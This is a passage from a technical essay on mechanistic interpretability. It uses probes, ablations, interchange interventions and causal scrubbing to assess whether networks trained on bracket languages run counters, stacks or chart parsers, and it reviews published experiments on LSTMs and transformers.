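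Geiger and colleagues found a real example of this in BERT, a language model released in 2018. They used a version trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word. For instance, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi". DAS found directions that seemed to represent whether one word implies the other, with an IIA of 100%. But a second rotation, restricted to those directions, separated them into parts for the identities of the two words, with an IIA of 97% or 98%. The directions therefore stored the two words rather than the relation between them. In the matching task, the same check failed to extract an object's identity from the directions for "these two match". A similar check on directions that seem to represent depth would look for the individual brackets within them.

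### What probes, ablation and scrubbing establish

Probes detect information whether or not the network uses it. Geiger and colleagues (2021) compared probes with interchange interventions on a BERT model that judged logical relations between sentences. Probes could predict the relation between two noun phrases from nearly every location tested, but the interventions showed that the model used this information at only a few of them. Probing alone would have suggested many locations for the algorithm's variable, most of them wrong.

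Ablation does establish that a network uses a hidden state. *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* (Geiger, Potts and Icard, 2023) lists several ways to disturb a hidden state besides setting it to zero, such as adding noise or removing the directions a probe can use to predict a concept. It cites experiments with this last method in which probing results did not correlate with a concept's causal role. But we usually can't use the counter to predict what an ablated network will answer, because a zeroed or noisy state need not correspond to any depth.

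An ablation with no effect is harder to interpret. The state may be irrelevant, or the network may store a second copy of the same quantity elsewhere. A second copy can also make a swap fail, so a failed swap at one location refutes only the claim that this location plays the role of D. The network may still have a depth variable elsewhere.

Causal scrubbing, developed by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests whether a hypothesis has left out anything important. Suppose the hypothesis is that the first half of a string affects the verdict only through D, and that a particular hidden state holds D. Scrubbing replaces that state with one from another string whose first half has the same depth, so "()((" could stand in for "(()(". It replaces the parts that are irrelevant under the hypothesis with states from randomly chosen strings. Performance should stay the same if the hypothesis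 is right, but it falls if the depth reaches the verdict by a route the hypothesis omits, because the random replacements disrupt that route.

Scrubbing as published never swaps in "((((" because that would change D. So a success supports the claim that the named parts are sufficient for the network's performance, but not the claim that a new depth would produce the verdict the counter predicts. Erik and his co-authors give an extreme case in a comparison of these methods on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. A hypothesis that all the information in every part of the network matters permits no replacements, so scrubbing always accepts it, although the hypothesis explains nothing. A commenter replied that the restriction to replacements that preserve the hypothesis's values is not essential to scrubbing, and that nobody had yet written up the extension.

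Scrubbing can be less strict in another way because it compares average performance before and after the replacements, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. But it can also be stricter than interchange interventions. If a variable influences the output by two routes, scrubbing treats the routes separately and can give each one a state from a different string. This produces combinations that ordinary swaps cannot, but the computation required can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

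Both methods usually compare only final outputs, whereas the equation for exact transformation covers every variable. A perfect IIA is therefore weaker evidence than it looks when an algorithm has several intermediate variables. Erik and his co-authors note that an explanation can include invented steps and still pass if those steps never affect the output. One remedy is to compare intermediate values as well, which requires an explicit map from network states to values such as depths.

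Swapping one variable at a time can also fail to detect a false explanation. The same post describes a network that runs several copies of one computation and outputs the majority result. Changing one copy never changes the majority, so an explanation that assigns a different task to each copy can agree with the network on every one-variable swap. Swapping several copies at once exposes the error. Testing algorithms that keep many values at once, such as the items on a stack or the cells of a chart, therefore requires swapping several variables together.

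## What would show that a network runs a counter

A counter computes each depth from the one before it. As a causal model, it has a variable D_t for the depth after t symbols, starts from D_0 = 0, and has the mechanism

D_t = D_(t−1) + v(x_t)

where x_t is the symbol at position t and v is +1 for "(" and −1 for ")". A network that runs this algorithm must have a state for every D_t, and changing one of these states must change all the later ones.

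The network's next output reveals little about any count it keeps. If the task is to predict which brackets may come next, the answer depends only on whether the depth is zero, so depths of 1 and 3 require the same answer. *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn, 2025) formally defines a counter machine as one whose moves each depend on the current symbol, a state from a finite list, and whether each counter is zero. The size of the count makes no difference until enough closing brackets have brought it down to zero.

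An experimenter therefore has to change a depth and follow the effects over several more symbols. Suppose a network reads "(())()" and we set the depth after the third symbol to 3 instead of 1. The table compares the counter with the machine that sums all the symbols again at every position.

| Symbol read | Depth with no change | Counter after the change | Summing machine after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
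| ( | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ( | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| ) | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| ) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| ( | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| ) | 0 | 2 | 0 |

After the change, both machines still allow a closing bracket at the third symbol, but only the counter allows one at the fourth.

Two more interventions would strengthen the case. If we set the third depth to 3 and the fourth to 0, a counter's next two depths should be 1 and 0, because the third depth affects later ones only through the fourth. And if we change the first three symbols while holding the third depth fixed, nothing after them should change. A network that computes later depths by looking back at those symbols would fail this test, even if its depths were always correct without intervention.

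Saying that a network runs a counter makes three claims: that one can read the nesting depth from its hidden states, that the network uses this depth, and that it updates the depth step by step. A network might store the depth without using it, or use a depth that it recomputes from scratch at every position.

### Depth in one-layer transformers

Tiwari and colleagues studied the first claim in small transformers trained on Dyck-1 and the Shuffle-k languages. A Shuffle-k string interleaves k balanced strings, each with its own type of bracket. Shuffle-2 therefore includes badly nested strings such as "([)]", and a pair of counters accepts exactly the strings in this language. The transformers had one layer with four attention heads and had to predict every legal next symbol at each position. The researchers then trained probes to predict the depth for each bracket type from the final hidden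 state.

The probes predicted the depth well, even those that could only compute weighted sums. To check that the probes weren't just memorising, the researchers trained control probes on randomised depths, and these scored close to chance. They also built a transformer directly from a known program for Dyck-1 and confirmed that their probes could find the depth in it. They did not claim that the trained networks used the depth, and they left how the networks updated it to later work.

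*Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (Singh, 2026) examines whether a network of the same design uses the depths that probes can read from it. Singh reports that the probes' selectivity, their accuracy minus that of the control probes, was 48.8 percentage points for Dyck-1, 68.7 for one of the bracket types in Shuffle-2, 83.6 for one in Shuffle-4 and 85.8 for one in Shuffle-6. Tiwari and colleagues had seen a similar rise in accuracy and suggested that depths are easier to read when they change less often. A simpler explanation may be that there are fewer depths to tell apart. In a string of 50 symbols, a single bracket type can reach a depth of 25, but with six types each has only about eight symbols, so its depth will seldom exceed four.

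Singh then took from each probe the direction w that contributed most to its predictions, and removed it from the final hidden state h:

h′ = h − α(w·h)w

Setting α to 0 changes nothing, and setting it to 1 removes the direction completely. In Shuffle-2, 4, 6 and 8, full removal reduced the share of strings with every prediction correct from 100% to nearly zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Singh concludes that the representation of depth is causally necessary for the network's performance. The paper shows no ablation for Dyck-1, the language where the probes were weakest.

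The collapse is less dramatic than it sounds, because one wrong prediction makes the whole string count as wrong. A network that got 90% of positions right, with independent errors, would get only about one 50-symbol string in 200 completely right. In Singh's experiments, accuracy per position fell much less. The random directions are also a weak control. In a state of 64 numbers, a random direction captures on average only 1/64 of the squared length of any given vector, so removing it rarely disrupts any particular information in the state. A stricter control would remove a direction that carries a lot of other information, such as the identity of the last symbol.

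Even if the effect is specific to w, it need not be an effect of depth. A network that stored only whether each depth is zero would make perfect predictions and would fail if we removed that information. The high selectivities suggest that the trained networks store more than this, but the ablation does not show that they use the rest, and at the last layer the prediction does not require it. Swapping a final state of depth 1 for one of depth 3 should leave the prediction unchanged, whether or not the network represents the two depths differently.

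The network may need only the depth divided by the position, rather than the depth as a whole number. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, constructed a transformer for Shuffle-k that computes this quotient for each bracket type, as the hand-built one for Dyck-1 does. They also found that the quotient correlates strongly with the hidden states of trained networks. It is enough for the predictions, although it equals 1 both after "(" and after "((". *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves that without positional encodings or a mask, attention similarly preserves only the ratio of the symbols, so "10" and "1100" get the same representation. Singh's networks did encode position, so they could in principle convert the quotient back into a depth.

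Singh's experiment changed only the final hidden states and passed them straight to the output stage without re-running the transformer. A change at one position could not affect any other, so the experiment did not test whether the network computes each depth from the previous one. Singh proposes intervening earlier in the network next, but with a single layer, there is no step-by-step updating to find. The network moves information between positions only once, before it has computed any depths, so it cannot compute the depth at position 4 from the depth at position 3.

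### When a stack is a counter

Both papers call what they found a stack. Describing Shuffle-k with stacks requires k of them, but each holds only one type of bracket, so, as with Dyck-1, it carries no information beyond its height. Swapping one stack for another therefore predicts the same output as swapping the corresponding numbers. The stack and counter hypotheses are the same model in these experiments, and they would receive the same IIA in any network, under any alignment.

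A more detailed model of the stack, with one variable for each place recording whether it is full, could distinguish a stack from a counter. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, built a network by hand that stores the height of a stack this way, with three 1s and a 0 representing a height of three out of a possible four. An experimenter could empty the second place and leave the third full, a state that matches no value of a counter. Neither Tiwari and colleagues nor Singh tested a model of this kind.

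### Recurrent networks that count up and down

A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and computes its new hidden state from the previous state and that symbol. A counter's mechanism has the same form, and a recurrent network can run one exactly. Hao built an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, that decides whether a string has more a's than b's. It stores one number, which rises by about 0.46 for each a and falls by the same amount for each b. All three claims about a counter are true of this network by construction.

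Researchers can use networks like this to check interpretation methods against a known answer. Hao tested five methods that score how much each input symbol matters to the output. One of them, saliency, gave every symbol in the counting task a score of zero, although every symbol changes the count. For another task, Hao built one network that counts and one that moves through a finite list of states. The two networks classified all inputs identically, but the scores for their symbols were very different.

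Interchange interventions can test whether trained recurrent networks run counters. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, used a number-matching task. The network reads a series of demonstration symbols, then a trigger symbol, and must produce as many response symbols as there were demonstration symbols, followed by an end symbol. The numbers ran from 1 to 20, and the researchers left 4, 9, 14 and 17 out of training to see whether the networks would generalise.

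Two programs were compared. The Up-Down program keeps a single number, the Count, which rises with each demonstration symbol and falls with each response, and the program ends when the Count returns to zero. The Up-Up program keeps separate counts of demonstrations and responses, and ends when they are equal. Both have a Phase variable, which records whether the trigger has appeared.

Suppose the base sequence has three demonstrations and one response so far, so its Count is 2. The source has two demonstrations and one response, so its Count is 1. After the source's Count is swapped into the base, the network should produce one more response and then stop. In some swaps, the source is still in the demonstration phase. If it has three demonstrations so far and the base has just produced its last response, the network should produce three more responses. This second kind of swap works only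 if the network represents a count the same way when counting up as when counting down.

Grant and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for directions that held each variable. A swap succeeded only if every remaining response and the end symbol matched the program's prediction, so the network had to continue correctly from the count it had been given. They tested the directions DAS found on new swaps. The table gives IIA for two kinds of recurrent network, the LSTM and the GRU. In one version of the task, demonstrations and responses used different symbols, and in the other they used the same one.

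| Network and task | Count (Up-Down) | Demonstration count (Up-Up) | Response count (Up-Up) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, different symbols | 95% | 48% | 42% |
| LSTM, different symbols | 99% | 54% | 54% |
| GRU, shared symbol | 37% | 25% | 40% |
| LSTM, shared symbol | 96% | 86% | 80% |

When the symbols differed, the Up-Down program clearly fitted better. This is good evidence for all three claims about a counter: the directions contain the count, changing them changes the behaviour as predicted, and the new value carries through the later steps. The third result is partly due to the architecture, since a recurrent network can access earlier symbols only through its hidden state. But the architecture does not guarantee that a separate part of that state can carry the count from one sequence to another.

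Grant and colleagues describe the number variable as graded because, in a GRU with different symbols, swaps succeeded less often as the counts grew and as the difference between the old and new counts increased. With a true counter, swapping in an 18 would work as often as swapping in a 3. They point out that the networks get more practice with small numbers during training, since counting to a large number means passing through the small ones, but they did not test whether this causes the effect.

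They also showed that correlation can be misleading. In an LSTM with 20 neurons, two neurons closely followed the count, but swapping both gave an IIA of only 40%.

The GRUs that used a shared symbol solved the task with more than 99% accuracy, yet neither program fitted them well. In one of these networks, the hidden state moved along a line during the demonstrations, returned to the start of a parallel line at the trigger, and then moved in the same direction again at a speed that depended on the target number. Grant and colleagues based a third program on this pattern. It moves towards a fixed endpoint, taking larger steps when fewer responses are needed. With a rotation, this program reached an IIA of only 58%.

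When the researchers allowed any invertible linear map instead of a rotation, IIA rose to between 92% and 99% for both the Up-Down and Up-Up counts, in both kinds of network and both versions of the task. Such a map can stretch and skew the coordinates, so its directions need not be at right angles. The researchers suggest that both programs may fit because the Count in Up-Down equals the difference between the two counts in Up-Up. The third program still scored only 72% and 89% in the two kinds of GRU they tested, so the linear maps could not fit every program equally well. But we can no longer tell from a high score under a linear map whether a network keeps one count or two.

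### Storing a count and recomputing it

Transformers behaved differently on the same task. Grant and colleagues trained two-layer transformers and looked for the Up-Down Count after the first layer. IIA was between 11% and 13%, depending on how the network encoded position. They then replaced the entire first-layer state at a response symbol with the state from another sequence. This should have changed the later responses if the network kept its count there, but they stayed the same in about 96% of trials, and in 95% for networks trained on a version of the task with filler symbols among the demonstrations. After the first layer, the network can move information between positions only once more, so a running count that later positions could use would have had to be in the state they replaced.

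Grant and colleagues also prove that a transformer needs at least t layers to carry a running state through t steps if it can compute each state only from the previous one. But a transformer can compute a sum without carrying a running state. In a one-layer network without positional encodings, they found that attention adds up contributions from the demonstrations and responses, which push the decision to stop in opposite directions. By inserting an extra contribution into this sum, they could move the stopping point with 100% accuracy. The network was using a count that it recomputed from the symbols at every step.

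Grant and colleagues studied two-layer networks with positional encodings. They assigned +1 to each demonstration and −1 to each response, and tested whether swapping these values changed the number of responses correctly. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 80%. It rose to 93.5% in networks trained with filler symbols, where the position of the trigger did not reveal the number of demonstrations. The networks trained without filler symbols had apparently relied partly on position, and so were not always counting.

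*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) shows that recomputation can replace a very wide range of step-by-step procedures. Instead of tracking a state, a network can combine neighbouring symbols into net changes, then keep combining the results in pairs until one remains. For 64 brackets, this takes six rounds rather than 64 steps. A counter that stops at a fixed floor and ceiling takes two layers. Liu and colleagues call these solutions shortcuts because they need few layers, though they can still be right on every input.

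Researchers disagree about whether recomputing a count is counting. Bhattamishra and colleagues write that transformers cannot maintain a counter directly, because they start from scratch at each step. *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (2023) treats the parallel and iterative methods as two fundamental ways to count. The disagreement is partly about what "counting" means. Both methods compute how many brackets are open, but only the iterative one gets each depth by updating the previous one, D_t = D_(t−1) + v(x_t). For a string of 50 brackets, the counter adds 50 numbers and stores only the latest total. Recomputing every depth separately requires adding 1,275 numbers and keeping the whole string available.

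A transformer that recomputes the depth at each position can still implement the causal model of the summing machine. Such a network computes and uses the depth, but it does not run a counter. This matters to anyone who wants to control the network, because correcting the depth at one position would not correct it in the rest of the string.

It is less clear that recomputation must fail on longer strings. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained networks on Shuffle-2 strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 101 to 150. An LSTM got every string right. A transformer without positional encodings got 93% right, while two versions with positional encodings got 63% and 4%. How a transformer encodes position seems to matter more here than the fact that it recomputes.

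Transformers can also store a count outside their layers. Grant and colleagues note that a network that writes out its intermediate steps can read them back as input. If it wrote the current depth after every bracket, an experimenter could change a written 2 to a 3 and see whether the network computed the next depth from the altered number or from the brackets alone.

### A classifier with two tests

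In another experiment, researchers used causal scrubbing to study a three-layer transformer that labels whole strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. The model labeled 99.99% of randomly generated strings correctly. It had no mask, so every position could attend to the entire string.

In their explanation, which involves no running depth, a first-layer attention head computes the proportion of opening brackets from each position to the end of the string. Later parts of the network check that the proportion for the whole string is exactly one half. They also check that no proportion exceeds one half, since no ending of a balanced string has more opening than closing brackets. These tests correspond to a counter's two conditions, read from right to left, but the network checks them in separate attention heads. For "(()(", the proportions starting from the right are 1, 1/2, 2/3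 and 3/4, so the string fails both tests.

The researchers scored the explanation on a scale where 100% was the original network's performance and 0% was its performance when they shuffled its outputs randomly among the strings. A simple version, which only matched heads to tests, recovered 88%. The head assigned to the first test also rejected many strings that had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but began with ")". Adding a check of the first bracket to the explanation raised the score to 93%. A more detailed version, which also included how the network computed and used the proportions, recovered 72%.

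That 72% is weaker evidence than it looks. The scale measures loss, a penalty that grows steeply when a network is confidently wrong, and shuffling this confident network's outputs produces an enormous loss of 4.30. The detailed explanation had a loss of 1.22. Since 26% of the strings were balanced, giving every string a 26% chance of being balanced would have produced a loss of only about 0.57. The researchers conceded that their detailed explanation did worse than a constant guess, but argued that it was still informative because scrubbing leaves the network as confident as before, so each error adds a lot to the loss. The scores support a rough division between two tests but leave much of the detail unexplained, including exactly which proportions the network uses. The network's first-layer head also gave some attention to brackets before the starting position, and allowing for this raised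 the score for the second test from 77% to 84%.

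## What would show that a network runs a stack

Two counters, one for each bracket type, hold the same values after "([" as after "[(", because each string leaves one round and one square bracket open. A stack also records the order in which the brackets opened, so it requires "])" after "([" and ")]" after "[(".

As a causal model, the stack has a variable S_t that lists the open brackets after t symbols. It computes S_t from S_(t−1) and the next symbol by a push or a pop. Suppose the base input is "([" and the source input is "[(". If we replace the base's whole list with the source's, the stack must close with ")" and then "]". If we replace only the top item, the list becomes two round brackets, so the stack must produce ")" twice. If we replace only the bottom item, the next closing bracket is still "]", but the one after it changes from ")" to "]".

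Other procedures respond differently. After "([", a procedure with two counters, one for each bracket type, allows the closing brackets in either order, and the whole-list swap changes nothing because the counts are equal. A cruder procedure stores only the most recent opening bracket and keeps matching it even after it is closed, so it correctly gives "]" first and then wrongly gives "]" again.

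A network could also keep no list and instead search the string, before producing each closing bracket, for the nearest opening bracket that is still open. Without interventions, its outputs are the same as a stack's. If we replace all its hidden states at the second symbol with those from "[(", the first closing bracket becomes ")". The network then searches again and finds the "(" at the first position, which the swap did not change, so the second closing bracket is also ")".

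| Procedure | After "([", no swap | Whole state swapped | Top item swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two counters | either, then the other | no change | no top item to swap |
| Latest opening bracket only | ] then ] | ) then ) | ) then ) |
| Search for the nearest open bracket | ] then ) | ) then ) | ) then ) |
| Stored stack | ] then ) | ) then ] | ) then ) |

Swapping the top item therefore can't tell a stored stack from a search. Swapping the whole state can.

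Recurrent networks can literally run a stack. Hewitt and colleagues designed an LSTM for Dyck-(k, m) with a memory of m slots. An LSTM's gates are numbers between 0 and 1 that control what its memory adds, keeps and reveals. In this design, one gate lets an opening bracket into the first empty slot, and another clears the last full slot when a closing bracket arrives. A third reveals only the top slot to the output stage. This network would pass all the swaps for a stored stack, with each item aligned to its slot. Hewitt and colleagues also trained LSTMs on these languages, but they measured only the predictions, so the trained networks may work differently from the designed one.

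### Finding the open bracket by its depth

A transformer can attend to the whole string so far, so it doesn't need to carry a list. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021) describes a two-layer design built by hand. The first layer computes the depth at every position. In the second layer, each position attends to the nearest opening bracket with the same depth. In "([]{}", the depths are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1. The last position attends to the first symbol, which is the only opening bracket with depth 1, so if the next symbol is a closing bracket, it must be ")".

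This method always finds the right bracket. If the bracket it found were already closed, the depth would have dropped below its current value since then, and only a later opening bracket at the same depth could have raised it again. The method would have chosen that later bracket instead, because it is nearer.

In *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020) found attention patterns compatible with a stack in trained transformers that received a special starting symbol. With two bracket types, these networks reached 58.82% accuracy on long strings, while networks without the symbol failed completely.

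Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on Dyck-(20, 10). The first layer attended broadly and seemed to compute depth, and the second attended to the most recent unclosed bracket. When these networks made mistakes at ordinary depths, the second layer tended to attend to a bracket two levels too deep or too shallow. Their internal vectors gave odd and even depths opposite signs, which makes neighbouring depths easy to tell apart but doesn't help separate depths that differ by two. A search that compares depths imprecisely would produce this error, but there is no obvious reason why a faulty push or pop would.

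### What the network stores and what it needs

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, tested which of these quantities affect the output. Their transformers also had two layers with one head each. They trained networks of three widths on 10,000 strings from Dyck-(20, 10), and others on 200,000 strings from each of four harder languages, with up to 40 bracket types and depths up to 18. The main measure, accuracy on closing brackets at least ten positions after their partners, was between 98.2% and 100% for Dyck-(20, 10) and above 99.8% for the harder languages.

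Sharma and colleagues looked for three quantities: the depth, the distance between two brackets in the parse tree, and the top of the stack, meaning the latest bracket still open. A probe on the final hidden states identified the type of the top bracket perfectly. In the main Dyck-(20, 10) network, the probe's predictions had a correlation of only 0.67 with the true depth and 0.35 with the true distance. Its errors on distance were larger than those from always guessing the average. The paper describes all three quantities as decodable, which overstates the result for distance.

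They then removed the directions used by the probes from the final hidden states. Removing depth did not lower accuracy in the harder languages. Removing two distance directions did not lower it either, and removing eight lowered it by 1.5 percentage points. Removing two random directions lowered it by about 20 points, and removing eight lowered it by about 49. This is probably because random directions overlap with those that encode the bracket type, while the distance directions mostly do not.

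Attention to the top of the stack mattered far more than a randomly chosen connection. Sharma and colleagues blocked the second layer's attention from the position that predicts a closing bracket to the bracket it should match. In the harder languages, this lowered accuracy by an average of 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, while blocking a randomly chosen connection lowered it by 0.014.

| Types, maximum depth | Attention on the top bracket | Accuracy | Accuracy after blocking | Random guess |
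|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 18 | 98.6% | 99.99% | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| 30, 14 | 98.3% | 99.81% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 40, 10 | 99.0% | 99.93% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| 40, 18 | 98.3% | 99.86% | 2.7% | 2.5% |

The random connection is an easy comparison to beat, since over 98% of the attention goes to the top bracket, leaving almost none for any other connection. The scores after blocking are more informative. If the network closes whichever bracket it now attends to, that bracket will have the right type only about as often as a random guess would. So the network seems to have no other record of the top bracket that could correct the error.

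In another experiment, a kind of interchange intervention, Sharma and colleagues changed the type of one opening bracket so that the network predicted the wrong partner for it, then copied in hidden states from the original string. At the position that predicts the closing bracket, copying the state from before the second layer's attention never restored the right answer, while copying the state from after it always did. They point out that the later copy was guaranteed to work, because everything after that step depends only on the restored state. The earlier copy was not guaranteed to fail, and its failure counts against a stored stack, because a network that carried a stack forward would already have the top bracket's type at that position before the last round of attention.

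Depth does seem to help the network find the top bracket. An attention score compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from a position it could attend to. In an appendix, Sharma and colleagues removed the probes' directions from the second layer's queries and keys. The share of attention on the top bracket fell by 0.78 with 8 dimensions removed and by 0.89 with 32. Keeping only those dimensions also did harm, so the search needs other information too. They compared these drops with the small effects of changing the final hidden states, but they report no control that removed random directions from the queries and keys. That control would be useful because random directions did so much damage elsewhere.

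The timing also explains why these results don't contradict those of Singh, whose Shuffle-k networks got almost no strings completely right after the same kind of removal. In Shuffle-k, a closing bracket is legal whenever its own type has a depth above zero, so the output stage still needs depth information. In a Dyck language, the type of the top bracket determines which closing bracket is legal. The network has already found that bracket by the final hidden state, so it no longer needs depth to predict the closing bracket. Depth still determines whether the string may end or another bracket may open, but Sharma and colleagues' accuracy measure excludes those predictions.

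The mechanism varied between networks. When Sharma and colleagues repeated the training from other random starting weights, one network reached similar accuracy with the specialised attention in its first layer. The design that computes depth and then searches by it can't explain this network, because no earlier layer could have computed the depth. Sharma and colleagues leave open how that network works.

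Sharma and colleagues also trained the same kind of transformer on English sentences made from a template. Each sentence had a subject, up to three prepositional phrases with singular or plural nouns, and a marker where the verb belonged. The network had to choose the verb form that agreed with the subject. Networks from four random starts all scored above 99%. In three of them, blocking the second layer's attention from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth partly used its first layer, and failed only when the connection was blocked in both layers. This shows that finding a single earlier word through attention is not limited to brackets. It provides little evidence about stacks, because each sentence has one subject to find and no nested dependencies to close in order. They acknowledge that both tasks depend on retrieving a single symbol, which may favour this kind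 of attention.

### Does looking back count as running a stack?

These networks never push or pop anything, so one could conclude that they don't run a stack. The interventions partly support this conclusion. After a swap of the whole state, a search produces ")" twice, while a stack produces ")" and then "]". The search also has access to brackets that a stack has discarded. If we changed the depth that the third position of "([]" searches for from 1 to 2, the network should find the square bracket and try to close it again. Sharma and colleagues did not test this, because their swaps changed bracket types but not depths.

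A programmer might reply that many ordinary stacks work this way. A common method stores the items in an array, a numbered row of memory cells, with a pointer to the top item. Popping an item only moves the pointer down by one, so the old item stays in memory until a later push overwrites it, and someone who tampered with the pointer could read it again. In the transformer, the string corresponds to the array and the depth corresponds to the pointer. Choosing the nearest bracket at a given depth has the same effect as overwriting older ones. If the array program runs a stack, then the network's access to discarded items doesn't rule out that it runs one too.

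The comparison fails in two places, though. The program computes its pointer from the previous pointer, while the network computes each depth directly from the symbols. Also, the program always stores the second item in the second cell, but the transformer stores it at the position where that bracket occurred, which is position 2 in "([" and position 4 in "()([". Constructive abstraction requires a fixed part of the network for each variable of the algorithm, so a model with a variable for "the second item" does not fit this network.

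A less detailed model does fit. It has two variables at each position, the depth and the type of the nearest unclosed bracket, and the type determines which closing bracket is legal. Both the array program and the search fit this model. There is good evidence that Sharma and colleagues' networks find the top of the stack. But saying that they run a stack suggests that they compute each stack from the previous one. The networks that find the bracket in their second layer can't do this, because that is their final layer and no later position can use the result.

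### Attention that doesn't look like a stack

Attending to the correct bracket is only one way to solve the task. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. They proved that, under mild conditions, such a network can predict perfectly at every length only if matching brackets balance each other, meaning that the attention score of an opening bracket minus the score of its partner is the same whichever closing bracket the network is processing. They also proved that some networks that satisfy this condition do predict perfectly.

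In the proof, each opening bracket contributes a vector that identifies its type and depth, and the matching closing bracket contributes the same vector with the opposite sign, scaled so that the two cancel. For "([]", the square brackets cancel, leaving only the vector for a round bracket at depth 1. In general, the sum contains one vector for each bracket still open, and the feed-forward stage can then identify the deepest one.

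A network that attends equally to every position satisfies the condition. Its attention pattern looks nothing like a stack, but its hidden state contains every item on the stack, each labelled with its depth. The networks with stack-like attention need to retrieve only the top item. However, the equal-attention network still doesn't push or pop, because it recomputes the whole sum from the earlier symbols at each position.

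Blocking random connections could help distinguish the two mechanisms. With equal attention, blocking attention to one bracket of a closed pair would leave its partner's vector uncancelled in the sum, and the network might treat a closed bracket as open. In Sharma and colleagues' networks, blocking random connections did almost no damage, which suggests that the networks don't rely on this cancellation.

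Wen and colleagues also trained two-layer networks with one attention head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 symbols from Dyck-(2, 4). All the networks predicted at least 97% of closing brackets correctly, but most of their attention patterns were not stack-like. The patterns also varied with the random starting weights. Across 40 starts, the average squared difference between two networks' patterns on one test string was 2.20 with an encoding of position and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for patterns generated at random. When they fixed the first layer so that it passed on only each bracket's type and depth, the difference fell to 0.24. Networks that they forced to attend equally to every position were more than 99% accurate.

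A tidy pattern can be misleading too. Wen and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to copy strings of brackets. It attended only to closing brackets, which looks meaningful but doesn't help with copying, since the network can pass each symbol straight through. They also proved that inspecting any single weight matrix can fail to distinguish two networks that compute different functions. Deleting weights from one large random transformer can produce two such networks in which the inspected matrix is identical.

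In contrast to this variety, Friedman and colleagues and Sharma and colleagues both later found attention on the top bracket in networks trained with twenty or more bracket types. One possible reason, which neither group tested, is that the networks lacked room to store all the brackets, and looking up one takes much less space. The cancellation method in Wen and colleagues' proof uses a separate direction for each combination of type and depth. Dyck-(2, 4) needs 8 directions, and the networks had 50 dimensions. Dyck-(20, 10) would need 200, and the networks had at most 64.

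### When the stack has a limit

Because Dyck-(20, 10) limits nesting depth, a finite list of states and transitions (a finite automaton) is enough to handle it. The automaton needs one state for each possible stack of up to ten brackets, for a total of 1 + 20 + 20² + … + 20¹⁰, or about 1.08 × 10¹³ states. In theory, then, we could describe any network that handles this language correctly as a finite automaton.

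It is correct to describe the network as a finite-state machine, but that description fits any computer with a finite memory. Whether the network runs a stack depends on whether its states have parts. In a plain list of states, the ones for "([" and "((" are just two different entries. The stack description adds that they have the same bottom item and different top items, and that changing the top item changes the next closing bracket but not the one after it. Interventions on the network can test these claims. The stack description also needs only two short rules, for pushing and popping, instead of a table with trillions of rows.

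A network could hardly have learned such a table. Sharma and colleagues' 10,000 training strings had an average length of 146.5 symbols, or about 1.5 million positions in total, so they contained at most about that many different stacks. There are 25.6 billion possible stacks of depth eight alone. On test strings that reached a depth of eight or more, the network still predicted at least 99.4% of the long-distance closing brackets correctly, although almost all the deepest stacks must have been absent from training. Hewitt and colleagues made a similar argument about their trained LSTMs, which made fewer than one error in 10,000 even though, for the larger languages, the training data contained only a small fraction of the possible stacks. The argument doesn't work for Dyck-(2, 4), because the training data could easily include all 31 possible stacks.

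Another test is to use strings nested more deeply than those in training. On such strings, Friedman and colleagues' networks predicted about 75% of long-distance closing brackets correctly, with some success at depths 11 and 12. A list of states that stopped at depth ten would not explain that success, but a true stack would have predicted all of the brackets correctly.

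## What would show that a network runs CKY or another chart parser

A stack parser follows one analysis of the string at a time. CKY keeps every phrase the grammar allows, including phrases from different trees. An experimenter can therefore test for a chart by removing one tree and checking whether another takes its place.

As a causal model, the chart has one variable for each span. T(i, j) is the set of nonterminals that can cover positions i to j. For a single symbol, it contains every nonterminal that the grammar can rewrite as that symbol. For longer spans, the mechanism is

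A is in T(i, j) if there is a rule A → BC and a split k such that B is in T(i, k) and C is in T(k+1, j)

The model accepts a string of n symbols if S is in T(1, n). A string of six symbols needs 21 of these variables.

### Removing one tree, then the other

The six rules for balanced brackets were S → SS, S → LR, S → LX, X → SR, L → "(" and R → ")". In both trees for "()()()", each pair of brackets is an S. One tree joins the first two pairs into an S over positions 1–4 and then adds the last pair. The other joins the last two pairs into an S over positions 3–6 and then adds the first pair in front.

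If we empty the cell for 1–4, CKY still accepts the string, because the cells for 1–2 and 3–6 combine into an S. If we empty 3–6 as well, no two neighbouring cells make an S over the whole string, so CKY rejects it. A parser that builds only the left-branching tree fails when we empty 1–4 alone.

| Procedure | 1–4 emptied | 3–6 emptied | Both emptied |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKY | accept | accept | reject |
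| Left-branching tree only | reject | accept | reject |
| Right-branching tree only | accept | reject | reject |
| Chart stored but not used | accept | accept | accept |

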